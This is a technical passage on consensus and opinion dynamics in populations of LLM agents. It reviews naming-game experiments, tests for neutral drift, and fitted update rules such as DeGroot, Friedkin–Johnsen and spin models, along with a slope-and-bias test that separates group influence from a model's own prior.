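Experiments with rewards show that why agents agree is a separate question from which option they agree on. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents played a naming game, in which randomly chosen pairs try to pick the same name. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents saw only their own last five interactions, and the prompt did not mention a larger population. With ten letters to choose from, populations of three of the four models settled on a shared letter by round 15, where a round is 24 interactions.

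Neutral drift is a poor explanation for this agreement. In a test with two letters, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their choice after 99.4% of first-round matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches, so they were responding to success as well as copying. Populations of 200 also took about as many rounds to agree as populations of 24, whereas under drift they would take about eight times as many.

Comparing population sizes is a generally useful check. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) gives N^(3/2) as the benchmark for how consensus time grows in the classical naming game, where agents keep lists of words and discard the alternatives after a success. Quadrupling the population therefore multiplies the number of interactions needed for consensus by 8, compared with 16 under drift.

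Chance may still pick the winner. Under neutral copying, a label's probability of winning equals its average share at the start, so two equally popular labels should each win about half the runs. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran the game 40 times per model with the letters Q and M, after finding no significant preference between them in agents with an empty memory. An exact binomial test compares the results with a fair coin:

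| Model | Runs won by the more successful letter | Runs won by the other | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 0 | below 0.000001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 0 | below 0.000001 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 4 | below 0.000001 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 | 0.08 |

Only the Claude result is compatible with chance, and even there 40 runs are too few to rule out a moderate bias. The outcome also depends on the labels. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y in all 40 runs but F over J in only 24, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.27).

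The bias in the Llama 3.1 runs appeared only once agents had some history. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn and 56.3% on their third. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped in its memory, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. If the letters were interchangeable, the two figures would be equal. Researchers should therefore test for neutrality with mirrored histories like these as well as with an empty memory. A preference that appears only in some histories can still come from the underlying model, which needs its own controls.

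Barrie and Törnberg object that the agents may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), the original team answers that the models described the prompt as a game between two players. A population could not agree if its agents permanently kept their first successful name, because different pairs start with different names. This is a good answer to the claim that the models replayed a known result, but it leaves open how much of the strategy came from training. Agents that earn points for matching may also behave differently from agents in an ordinary discussion.

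### Population size and network structure

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied much larger populations without querying a model at every step. With two words and a memory of five interactions, an agent can have only 1,365 histories. The researchers recorded each model's probability of choosing each word after every history, then simulated the game from these stored probabilities.

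Across four models and eleven word pairs, larger populations chose the same winner more consistently. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. The size at which the winner became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Researchers therefore can't assume that a population of 24 agents is in the lottery regime, or that results from it would hold for 1,000 agents.

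Tanaka's logistic rule fits the general trend but not every case. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and the population's preference reversed only with six or more agents. A fixed bias h can't explain this, because changing N changes the size of Γ but never its sign. Large Llama populations also failed to agree when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Their mixed state is another reason not to assume that lasting disagreement always means a population has split into two camps.

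The network can also change which word wins. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, used the same stored probabilities with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Of 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, 40 had the same usual winner on every network. The two exceptions were both GPT-4o pairs. In one, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents, and in all runs with more, when any two agents could meet. When each agent had only four random neighbours, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The reversal grew stronger with population size, so it was not due to chance. Winner counts from a fully connected population are therefore the wrong baseline for a sparse one.

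### How chance copying can imitate a split

Neutral drift eventually produces agreement in a population where everyone can meet, but the situation is different in one made up of communities that rarely talk.

Suppose 24 agents form two communities of 12 and choose between two labels, with α = 0.5 and m = 1. According to the formula, each community reaches U = 0.9 after about 930 internal interactions. The label each community settles on is random, so half the time the two end up with different labels. When they do, the result looks like EQUAL CAMPS, and the E-I index is close to −1 because almost every contact is between agents who agree, even though no agent had a preference and neither community was reacting against the other.

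Such a split can last a long time. A message from the other community moves one listener halfway toward the foreign label, which gives that label an average share of 0.5/12, or about 4%, in the listener's community. Under neutral copying, the label's chance of taking over equals its share, so one community switches after about 24 such messages on average. If one message in 5,000 crosses between the communities, the split lasts about 120,000 interactions.

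Repeated runs can distinguish this from a split with a systematic cause:

- If chance picks each community's label, the communities differ in about half the runs, and which community holds which label varies.
- If personas or other starting differences are responsible, the same community tends to take the same side every time.
- If the communities push each other apart, they differ in more than half the runs. With 20 runs, they would have to differ in at least 15 for a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

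The figure of one half assumes that both labels are equally likely to win. If one label wins in a share w of isolated communities, two communities differ in 2w(1 − w) of runs, which is only 18% when w is 0.9. With more than two labels, the expected share of runs in which they differ is 1 minus the sum of the squared winning shares.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) reports division among agents with no initial preference. Sixteen Gemini 2.0 Flash agents played a rewarded naming game with ten letters on eight networks, and each agent had three neighbours. First choices in 2,000 separate prompts were close to uniform. Over 432 runs, networks with tight clusters or central bottlenecks kept more competing letters than networks with short paths between agents. A longer memory made these divided populations settle sooner. The runs ended after 1,600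 interactions, so it is unclear whether the divisions would have lasted. The result shows that network structure can preserve a split without prior preferences, but it does not show that neutral drift caused the split, because the agents mostly chose whatever they expected their partner to play.

### A Gaussian-mixture model of interacting agents

In *Gaussian mixture models as a proxy for interacting language models*, Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues (2025) replaced each language model with a simple statistical one so that they could prove how often a population polarizes. The version they analyse has two topics, represented by normal distributions centred at −1 and +1 with standard deviation σ. Each agent has a memory of r numbers and a weight w, which is its probability of talking about the topic at −1. At each step, a random agent receives a number drawn from another agent's mixture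 of the two distributions, or occasionally from its own. The new number replaces the stored one farthest from it. The agent then sets its weight to the average probability that its stored numbers came from the topic at −1.

Wang and colleagues call the population polarized when every agent's weight is close to 0 or 1 and all its stored numbers lie near the matching topic. By this definition, a population in which all agents favour the same topic is also polarized, so the theorems are about certainty more than division.

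Under the first theorem, a population starting from any state has at least a fixed probability q > 0 of being polarized after (5r + 2)M steps, where M is the number of agents and r is how many numbers each agent stores. For 30 agents storing five numbers each, that is 810 steps. If the population is not polarized by then, it has at least the same chance in the next 810 steps, so the probability that it has never been polarized after n such blocks is at most (1 − q)ⁿ. Polarization is therefore certain to occur eventually, but it could take a very long time because the theorem doesn't give a practical value for q.

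The second theorem concerns how long a real division lasts. It assumes that agents hear only their k most similar peers and that each camp has more than k members. The population is then still polarized after s steps with a probability of at least

η^s × e^(−s/C^ℓ)

Here η is the chance that a number drawn from a topic lies within a distance ρ of its centre, C is e^(2(1−ρ)/σ²), and ℓ is the degree of certainty already reached. With 30 agents and ρ = 0.5, the guaranteed probability after about 200 steps is above 99.9% if σ is 0.1, but only 8% if σ is 0.2. These are lower bounds, so the 8% doesn't mean that the split will probably collapse. The restriction on contact is the main thing keeping the camps apart, because an agent whose k nearest peers all belong to its own camp hears only from that camp.

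Without that restriction, the camps were temporary. In one simulation with 30 topics and 30 agents who could all reach one another, only two camps remained by about step 75. In 50 longer runs with slightly different settings, every population had reached a single camp by step 200. The comparison system, 30 Llama 2 agents describing the prettiest flower, was down to two camps after about 22 steps and also reached one camp when run for longer. Stopping these runs earlier could have made a temporary split look stable.

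### How to test a result for neutral drift

To test a population for drift, researchers need many runs with the same agents, network and length. They can then count how often each answer wins and compare the counts with the shares of first answers. With two labels, five runs are too few, because even if the same label wins all five, the two-sided p-value is 0.06. It takes about 30 runs to have 80% power to detect a label that wins 75% of the time.

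For ratings on a scale, the equivalent test uses the group's mean opinion. Neutral copying can move the mean a long way in a single run, but the average over many runs stays at the starting value. If ten agents start with a mean opinion of +0.4, neutral copying could explain final means that scatter widely around that value, but not final means that are higher in run after run.

Even if the winning answer varies across runs as chance predicts, the agents may have done more than copy. The first speaker may have been random, but its argument may have convinced the others. Researchers can check this by repeating the runs with messages that give answers without reasons. If the agents agree just as quickly, there is little evidence that the arguments mattered.

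## Fitting opinion-dynamics models to the agents

Counting winners over many runs can rule out neutral drift, but it doesn't show what rule the agents follow instead. An opinion-dynamics model is a guess at that rule, written as a formula that predicts each agent's next opinion from the current ones. Researchers can fit several models to the same runs to test whether agents average the opinions they hear, hold on to their first opinion, ignore views far from their own or move toward a shared answer. These rules lead to different final populations, so which one the agents follow affects whether a split should last.

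### Five update rules

Each rule gives the opinion of agent i in round t + 1.

**DeGroot averaging.** This is the weighted averaging described earlier, written for a single agent:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weights wᵢⱼ are never negative and add up to 1 for each agent.

**Friedkin–Johnsen.** The agent averages in the same way but stays anchored to its initial opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = γ Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − γ) xᵢ(0)

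Here γ is the coupling, not the skewness as in the earlier formulas. At γ = 1 the rule is DeGroot averaging, and at γ = 0 no agent changes its opinion.

In a **bounded-confidence** model, an agent is influenced only by opinions within a distance ε of its own. In the Hegselmann–Krause version, one of the baselines in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics* (2026), the agent's new opinion is the average of all the opinions in that range.

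**Repulsion through signed ties.** The agent moves toward some neighbours and away from others:

xᵢ(t + 1) = xᵢ(t) + γ Σ sᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

The sign sᵢⱼ is +1 for a tie that attracts and −β for one that repels, where β is the strength of the repulsion.

**Common attractor.** Every agent moves a fraction q of the way toward the same opinion c, whatever the others think:

xᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − q) xᵢ(t) + q c

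| Rule | Dispersion | Camps |
|---|---|---|
| DeGroot averaging | normally falls to zero in a connected network | none last |
| Friedkin–Johnsen | falls, then stops above zero | starting camps can survive, closer together |
| Bounded confidence | falls within each cluster | one or more, depending on ε |
| Repulsion between two camps | grows until the camps reach the ends of the scale | two, increasingly extreme |
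| Common attractor | falls to zero while the mean moves to c | none last |

Bounded confidence can create camps where none existed. Suppose ten agents start evenly spaced from −0.9 to +0.9 and can all hear one another. With ε = 1.1, they agree on 0 after two rounds. With ε = 0.42, they end in two camps of five at −0.36 and +0.36. The variance falls from 0.33 to 0.13 even though the population has split.

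Repulsion is the only one of the five that can push two camps further apart. If two equal camps attract internally and repel each other, the gap between them grows each round by a factor of 1 + 2γβp, where p is the share of an agent's ties that lead to the other camp. With γ = 0.2, β = 0.5 and p = 5/9, the gap grows 11% per round, so camps starting at −0.3 and +0.3 would reach the ends of the scale in 12 rounds.

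### Equal camps with two kinds of anchor

Suppose the agents in EQUAL CAMPS all hear one another and give equal weight to all ten opinions, their own included. The average they hear is 0, so under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule each agent moves to 1 − γ times its initial opinion and stays there. At a coupling of 0.43 the camps end at ±0.57, and at 0.15 they end at ±0.85. These are the highest and lowest couplings that Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured with one neighbour in five recent models. The variance drops from 1 to 0.32 or 0.72, while the population form of the bimodality coefficient stays at 1. (If agents leave themselves out of the average, the camps end at ±0.54 and ±0.84.)

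The result depends on the anchor. If an agent instead mixes the average with its latest opinion, the rule becomes a form of DeGroot averaging, and the camps keep approaching each other:

| Coupling | Anchored to first opinion, round 1 | Round 10 | Anchored to latest opinion, round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | ±0.57 | ±0.57 | ±0.57 | ±0.004 |
| 0.15 | ±0.85 | ±0.85 | ±0.85 | ±0.20 |

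The two versions are identical after one round, so measuring opinions only before and after a single exchange can't show whether a split will last.

Yang's agents fit the second version better. When every agent could hear every other, populations of Claude Opus 4.8, the model with the lowest coupling, ended with a spread of 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, they would have kept about 85% of their initial disagreement. Yang also regressed agents' opinions in free-text discussions on their first opinion, their previous opinion and their neighbours' average. In the two models whose opinions moved appreciably, the weight on the first opinion was at most 0.08. Yang therefore limits the claim that low coupling preserves disagreement to sparse networks and to agents whose instructions tie them to their first opinion.

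### How to fit and compare the models

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. For every agent and round, use the recorded opinions to calculate what the model predicts for the next round.
2. Choose the parameters that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. This is one-step least squares.
3. Compare the models with a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and include a model in which nobody changes.
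4. Predict entire runs that played no part in the fitting, starting from their first opinions alone.
5. Simulate data from each fitted model, with the same number of agents and rounds and the same noise, and check that the procedure picks the right model.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, for step 3. For least squares, it is

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

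where n is the number of predicted opinions, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. As with AIC, the lowest value is best, but the penalty for extra parameters grows with the amount of data. Ten agents over 20 rounds give 200 predictions, so an extra parameter has to reduce the squared error by about 2.6% to pay for itself. A BIC difference of Δ corresponds roughly to odds of e^(Δ/2) to 1. In the subsidy discussions, the Friedkin–Johnsen model beat the runner-up by a median of 13.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 900 to 1, but by only 3.0 for GPT-4.1, or between 4 and 5 to 1. Even these odds are too generous, because the formula treats the errors of agents in the same run as independent.

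The best-fitting model can still predict poorly. For Claude Sonnet 5, that model included a pull toward the extremes and had a typical one-step error of 0.087, which is small mainly because opinions change little from one round to the next. When the researchers gave the model only the starting opinions, its error over the run was 0.235, compared with 0.264 for assuming that no agent's opinion changed. The best-fitting model also varied by topic. On a four-day working week, the Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted Claude Sonnet 5 best.

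Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report that their procedure recovered known models and parameters from synthetic data. That check should include rating noise, because regression to the mean can also look like influence here. Suppose ten agents never change their minds and half the variance in their ratings is noise. The best prediction of an agent's next rating is then halfway between its current rating and the group's mean. A one-step fit would therefore yield an averaging model with a coupling of 0.5. Fitting the same models to a no-interaction control shows how much apparent coupling arises without any messages.

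Some starting opinions also make it impossible to tell certain rules apart. If a group's mean opinion starts at 0 and the common attractor is also at 0, averaging and attraction predict the same movement. Researchers can separate the two rules by starting runs from different means, as Yang's slope-and-bias test does.

### What the models need in order to track agents

*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the first two rules to conversations about a fictional person named Noah. Five copies of a model started with stances ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative and wrote messages for 20 rounds. A sentiment classifier turned the messages into numbers.

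| Model | Sum of squared errors, DeGroot | Sum of squared errors, Friedkin–Johnsen |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.009 | 0.115 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.107 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.328 | 0.567 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.468 | 0.978 |
| Mistral Large | 1.103 | 1.653 |

DeGroot averaging has the smaller error in the table because the two columns come from different conversations. On the same data it could never have the smaller error, since it is a special case of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In the Friedkin–Johnsen condition, agents' prompts also contained their initial opinions, so the table can't show which rule describes the agents better. A small error is also hard to interpret without a no-change model for comparison, since almost any rule predicts agents well if they settle quickly.

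He and colleagues estimated a separate weight for every pair of agents, which takes 20 parameters for five agents, and they report no test on held-out runs. The weights look unstable. In a conversation among five different models, the DeGroot fit put 76% of DeepSeek V3's weight on Qwen2.5 and none on DeepSeek V3 itself, while the Friedkin–Johnsen fit put 66% on Mistral Large and none on Qwen2.5. The change of prompt may explain some of this difference. But as agents converge, their opinions also become nearly interchangeable as predictors, so very different weights fit almost equally well. Interpreting such weights as trust between models would be unwise.

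Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested which components improve predictions on new runs. Thirty agents posted about climate change, vaccines or gun control on randomly generated networks. For each combination of topic and model (small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3), the researchers fitted eight rules to 24 runs and tested them on another eight. The fullest rule combined averaging, an anchor, extra weight for like-minded neighbours, and a pull toward a common opinion b, which they call bias. Without the extra weighting, it is

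xᵢ(t + 1) = λ₁ Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + λ₂ xᵢ(0) + λ₃ b

where the three λ weights add up to 1.

The common pull mattered most, and adding it cut the accumulated error in the predicted mean opinion by up to 88%. The anchor and the preference for like-minded neighbours barely helped. In the fullest model, the common pull had a weight of 0.17 to 0.37, compared with 0.004 to 0.17 for the neighbours' opinions and at most 0.04 for the agent's first opinion. In a few cases, such as Llama 3.1 agents discussing vaccines, a rule with no social influence predicted the mean best.

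The results for variance matter more for polarization. Adding the common pull to the Friedkin–Johnsen model raised the error in predicted variance by 6% to 21% in all nine combinations, though Probine and colleagues describe this error as relatively unchanged. The pull is needed to predict how the average opinion moves, but it doesn't explain how far apart the agents remain.

The fitted pull is also an imperfect measure of what a model "believes". Probine and colleagues warn that it may include effects of the prompts and of the method for measuring stance, which compared each post's embedding with a supporting and an opposing text. Before an agent's first post, its recorded opinion was the score of its instructions, so the switch to scoring posts could itself look like a shift toward a common value.

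They also tried estimating a weight for every tie. For Llama 3.1 agents discussing climate change, this lowered the error on the training runs by about 3% but raised the error in the mean on held-out runs from 0.25 to 0.31.

A model can also reproduce the group's behaviour with the wrong mechanism. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* fitted statistical models to populations of 48 agents who saw only their neighbours' beliefs. The model that best matched the level of consensus used the beliefs of the whole population, which no agent could see. In populations that mixed differently trained language models, the best predictions of individual agents' final beliefs also required knowing which language model each agent ran on. A good match for the group is therefore weak evidence about how its members update, and researchers should test a fitted model on the outcome they make claims about.

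### Measuring coupling by changing a neighbour's opinion

Fitted weights are hard to interpret partly because agents in a discussion may move together for reasons other than influence. Yang avoided this problem by setting the neighbour's opinion experimentally. In each trial, an agent with the same starting opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 learned that a neighbour held opinion v, and then gave an updated opinion. Yang varied v across trials and calculated the slope of the updated opinion against v. A slope of 0 means that the agent ignores the neighbour, and a slope of 1 means that any change in the neighbour's opinion changes the agent's updated opinion by the same amount.

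| Model | Coupling to one neighbour |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 |

If the neighbour's opinion rises from 40 to 60, a DeepSeek agent's answer rises by about 8.6 points and a Claude agent's by 3. The 95% intervals for the coupling were less than 0.025 wide, and rewording the prompt made little difference. But an impersonal number had almost the same effect as a neighbour's opinion, with slopes of 0.50 and 0.47 for DeepSeek in a separate test. The coupling therefore measures how strongly a model responds to a number in its input, whether or not the number comes from another agent.

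Yang also tested for repulsion by giving agents strong opinions and a hostile neighbour. In all five models, agents either moved toward the neighbour or stayed where they were, so β was never positive. In populations with two opposed communities, the gap shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. When the instructions gave agents a confirmation bias, the gap ended at 102% to 109%. Yang calls this induced polarization, but the increase is so small that the instructions mostly preserved an existing division.

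Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended up further apart after discussion than in the control. This is compatible with the absence of repulsion, because if discussion slowed a private drift toward agreement, it would produce the same result without any agent moving away from another.

### Coupling to one neighbour and to a group

One-neighbour coupling failed to predict what happened in larger discussions. Yang also measured group coupling, the response of an agent's stance to a group whose members argued in ordinary text, and then ran discussions among six agents. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had group couplings of 0.22 and 0.21, and their populations converged to average spreads of 3.0 and 4.6 points. These two populations converged even though their models had the lowest one-neighbour couplings of the five tested. They also had the smallest final spreads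 on sparser networks and in groups of ten. The other three models had group couplings of 0.01 or less, and their six-agent populations kept spreads of 59 to 76 points.

Yang then added eleven models with downloadable weights. Across all sixteen models, group coupling and final spread had a correlation of −0.70 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.48, p = 0.008), so agents running on models with stronger group coupling tended to end closer together. Group coupling explains about half the variation in final spread. Mixtral 8x22B was a clear exception, with high group coupling but little convergence. Llama 3.1 70B had a coupling of −0.10, which would be weak repulsion if it is more than noise.

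**The additivity argument.** Yang argues that the contrast between the two couplings is a problem for the classical models. Suppose an agent responds to its neighbours only through a weighted sum of their opinions, no weight is negative, and a higher sum never lowers the agent's next opinion. Five neighbours who state the same opinion should then pull the agent as hard as one neighbour would if the agent averages, and normally harder if each neighbour adds influence. An agent that responds to one neighbour should therefore never ignore a unanimous group. Yet across the 15 language models with both measurements, the two couplings had a rank correlation of −0.48.

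That correlation is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and it is weaker evidence than Yang claims. The argument sets a minimum for each model's group coupling, but if extra neighbours add more influence in some models than in others, the correlation across models can be negative even when every model meets its minimum. Individual models provide a better test, and DeepSeek's results are hard to reconcile with averaging. Its coupling to a single neighbour was 0.43 when the neighbour gave a number and 0.27 when it gave a written argument, but its coupling to a group that argued in text was about 0.01.

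The two tests also differed in more than the number of neighbours. When Yang used groups of five that stated only numbers, coupling rose from 0.15 to 0.42 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.67 for GPT-5.5, as the classical models allow. Yang also counts bounded confidence as an additive model, but in it neighbours beyond the threshold have no influence, so an agent could respond to a moderate neighbour and ignore a distant group. A fairer experiment would vary only the number of neighbours and keep their arguments and distance the same.

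Researchers should measure coupling in the same kind of exchange that their study uses, with the same number of neighbours and the same form of message.

### A spin model of biased consensus

When agents choose between two options, researchers can borrow a model from the physics of magnets, in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, codes the options as +1 and −1 and follows their average, m. In a large population it changes as

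m(t + 1) = tanh[(λz × m(t) + h) ÷ T]

Here λ is conformity, z is the number of other agents each agent sees, h is the agents' own bias toward +1, and T is noise, which Okawa equates with the sampling temperature. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1.

When m is small, tanh hardly changes its input, so without bias each round multiplies m by about λz/T. A chance majority therefore fades if λz/T is below 1 and grows until most agents agree if it is above 1. The conformity threshold is λz/T = 1, and near it a weak bias can have a large effect. For example, if h/T is 0.05, an isolated agent chooses +1 with a probability of 52.5%. The share of the group choosing +1 settles at about 61% when λz/T is 0.8, and at 94% when it is 1.5.

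Okawa tested the model on debates in which agents chose between two symbols or assigned a task to "Jane" or "John". The software could make one option more likely by a controlled amount. Even a slight bias led to near-complete agreement at low temperatures, but not at high ones. With 11 agents, the change was gradual, as the theory predicts for small groups, so the experiments don't demonstrate a sharp threshold.

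The effect of temperature is weak evidence for conformity, because identical agents that never communicate also agree more when there is less noise. With λ = 0 and h = 0.1, the formula gives m = 0.10 at T = 1 and 0.76 at T = 0.1. The change over rounds is more informative, because agents answered independently in the first round and, at low temperatures, agreed more within a few rounds. Okawa also estimated the parameters from groups of three identical agents and used them to predict the behavior of groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. The predictions were close, and the mixed groups reached weaker consensus.

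The fitted conformity values are less convincing. Okawa estimated them by one-step least squares on m, with the influence of outliers reduced. In the task with names, conformity was positive for Llama and DeepSeek but negative for the GPT models, which the paper describes as weaker conformity. In the formula, a negative λ means that agents move against the majority, so interaction would reduce a shared bias rather than amplify it. Agreement among those agents would then have to come from the bias itself. The fit may also have failed to separate conformity from bias, since a group that stays near the same value of m gives little information about how its members respond to a change in the majority.

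## Separating group influence from the model's own opinion

If a model's own opinion on a question is +0.8, its copies may all drift toward +0.8 during a discussion, whatever opinions they started with. The result looks like consensus, and if the agents began with a mean opinion of +0.4, it also looks like group polarization. This drift toward the model's own opinion is called prior pull.

A no-interaction control reveals the pull of the model's own opinion only if agents drift toward that opinion when left alone. Agents may keep an assigned stance until something prompts them to reconsider it, as each round of discussion does. They would then keep their stance in the control and change it in the discussion, even if the other agents' opinions had no effect.

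### The slope-and-bias test

A group that averages its members' opinions ends near its own starting mean, while a group under strong prior pull ends near the model's opinion wherever it began. Yang turned this difference into a test:

1. Ask fresh copies of the model for their opinion, without a persona or a discussion. This solo opinion is an estimate of p, the answer the model favours.
2. Create populations with different mean opinions, and measure each agent's opinion before the discussion.
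3. Run the discussion several times from each starting mean.
4. Regress the final mean on the starting mean. A slope near 1 indicates averaging, and a slope near 0 indicates prior pull.
5. Calculate the bias, which is the average final mean minus the average starting mean.

The relation between slope and pull follows from the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with a common pull, the form that Probine and colleagues fitted. Here each agent gives a weight of γ (the coupling) to its neighbours' average, η to the model's opinion p, and the remaining 1 − γ − η to its own first opinion. If every agent has the same total influence on the others, averaging over agents gives an equation for the mean m* at which the group settles, where m₀ is the starting mean:

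m* = γ m* + (1 − γ − η) m₀ + η p

Solving for m* gives

m* = (1 − κ) m₀ + κ p, with κ = η ÷ (1 − γ)

The slope is therefore 1 − κ, and the bias is κ(p − m₀). Stronger coupling raises κ because it leaves less weight on the agents' starting opinions. If η is 0.1, κ rises from 0.12 at a coupling of 0.15 to 0.5 at a coupling of 0.8, so discussion can amplify a weak pull toward p.

In an invented example, two models discuss the same question from four starting means:

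| Starting mean | Final mean, model A | Final mean, model B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.17 | −0.59 |
| −0.2 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Model A has a slope of 0.3, so κ is 0.7. Its bias is 0.35 at an average starting mean of 0, so p is 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. If model A's solo opinion is also about 0.5, prior pull is a good explanation. Model B has a slope of 1 and no bias. A study that used only the starting mean of 0.6 would have missed the difference between the models, because neither population moves much from there.

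Agents that never change their minds also produce a slope of 1, so researchers should check that dispersion fell before attributing the slope to group influence. Unequal influence can also shift the mean without any pull from the model's prior, because the group moves toward its most influential members. This shift affects the bias but not the slope, provided researchers create the different starting conditions by moving every agent's opinion by the same amount.

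The result also depends on the length of the run. The formula assumes that agents stay anchored to their first opinion, but Yang's own regressions suggest that the agents that moved were anchored to their latest one. If so, the slope after T rounds is (1 − η)^T. With η = 0.1, the slope is 0.66 after four rounds and 0.12 after twenty, so the same agents could look like averagers in a short study and look dominated by the model's opinion in a long one.

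### Results by model and topic

Yang ran the test on six claims with four models, five times each. The table gives the bias on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work, social media, nuclear power, GMO safety | −0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +1.5 | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.3 to 0.0 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
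| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On the four topics in the first row, slopes were near 1 in every model. On the flat-Earth claim, Claude's slope was −0.07, so its populations ended near the same opinion wherever they started. For a solo opinion of about 2 and an average starting mean of about 48, the formula predicts a bias of −46, almost exactly what Yang measured. This match is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems, because any process that takes every group to the solo opinion would give the same number.

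Yang classifies the results as either averaging or artefact, but several fall between the two. If the model's opinion on the vaccine claim is about 1 and the starting means were the same, κ is about 0.6 for Claude and GPT-5.5, so the starting opinions still mattered. For DeepSeek, κ is about 0.14. Yang describes DeepSeek as averaging on this claim, although the 95% interval for its bias (−8.3 to −4.7) excludes zero.

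Another problem with the vaccine and flat-Earth claims is that the model's opinion lies at the bottom of the scale. Any process that keeps lowering the ratings would leave every group near 0 and produce a flat slope, even if the model favored no particular answer. Yang therefore used numerical facts with answers well inside the scale. If one group rises from 15 to 71 and another falls from 90 to 71, the ends of the scale can't explain their final opinion. A numerical question also contains no statement to agree or disagree with, so agreement bias can't explain the result either.

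| Model | Slope, Earth's surface covered by water (71%) | Slope, water in the human body (60%) | Slope, oxygen in air (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Each of these slopes comes from three repetitions, and some are imprecise. GPT-5.5's slope of 0.72 has a standard deviation of 0.36 across repetitions. But the contrast between Qwen and Gemini is clear. Because Gemini agents average, a population of them that starts with a badly wrong figure for the Earth's water keeps it, even though Yang calls averaging "genuine".

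A model's behaviour in this test may not carry over to other discussions. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found that a pull toward a common opinion best described most of their Gemini 3.7 Flash runs. They used a newer model, a policy question and written statements, any of which could explain the difference.

### Convergence on accurate beliefs

The best-known evidence that a model's prior pulls on its agents' opinions comes from *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave ten GPT-3.5 agents personas with opinions from −2 to +2. At each of 100 steps, one random agent wrote a tweet and another read it and reported its view, which a separate model converted into a number. The 15 topics all had a known answer, such as whether global warming is real, and each had a true wording and a false one.

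Opinions started with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49.

| Wording | Instructions | Final mean | Final standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | no confirmation bias | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | strong confirmation bias | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | no confirmation bias | +0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | strong confirmation bias | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without added instructions, the agents moved toward rejecting false statements and, less reliably, toward accepting true ones (+0.52, standard error 0.31). Agents that answered repeatedly without interacting also tended toward the truth, so Chuang and colleagues attributed the convergence to a bias in the model.

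The strong confirmation-bias instruction told agents to dismiss completely any information that contradicted their beliefs. Chuang and colleagues say that it produced fragmentation, but the final standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.52 are close to or below the starting value. The instruction mostly preserved the disagreement that the personas had introduced. (With a different type of memory, the true wording did end somewhat higher, at 1.65.)

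On global warming, the researchers also varied the starting opinions. When all ten agents began by strongly agreeing that it was a hoax, they moved from +2 to −1.3. Averaging would leave a unanimous group where it started, so this shift is strong evidence against averaging. Some of the shift may have occurred before the discussion, because the starting value was the opinion written in the persona, not a measured answer. With the true wording, ten agents that began by strongly denying global warming moved only from −2 to −1.2.

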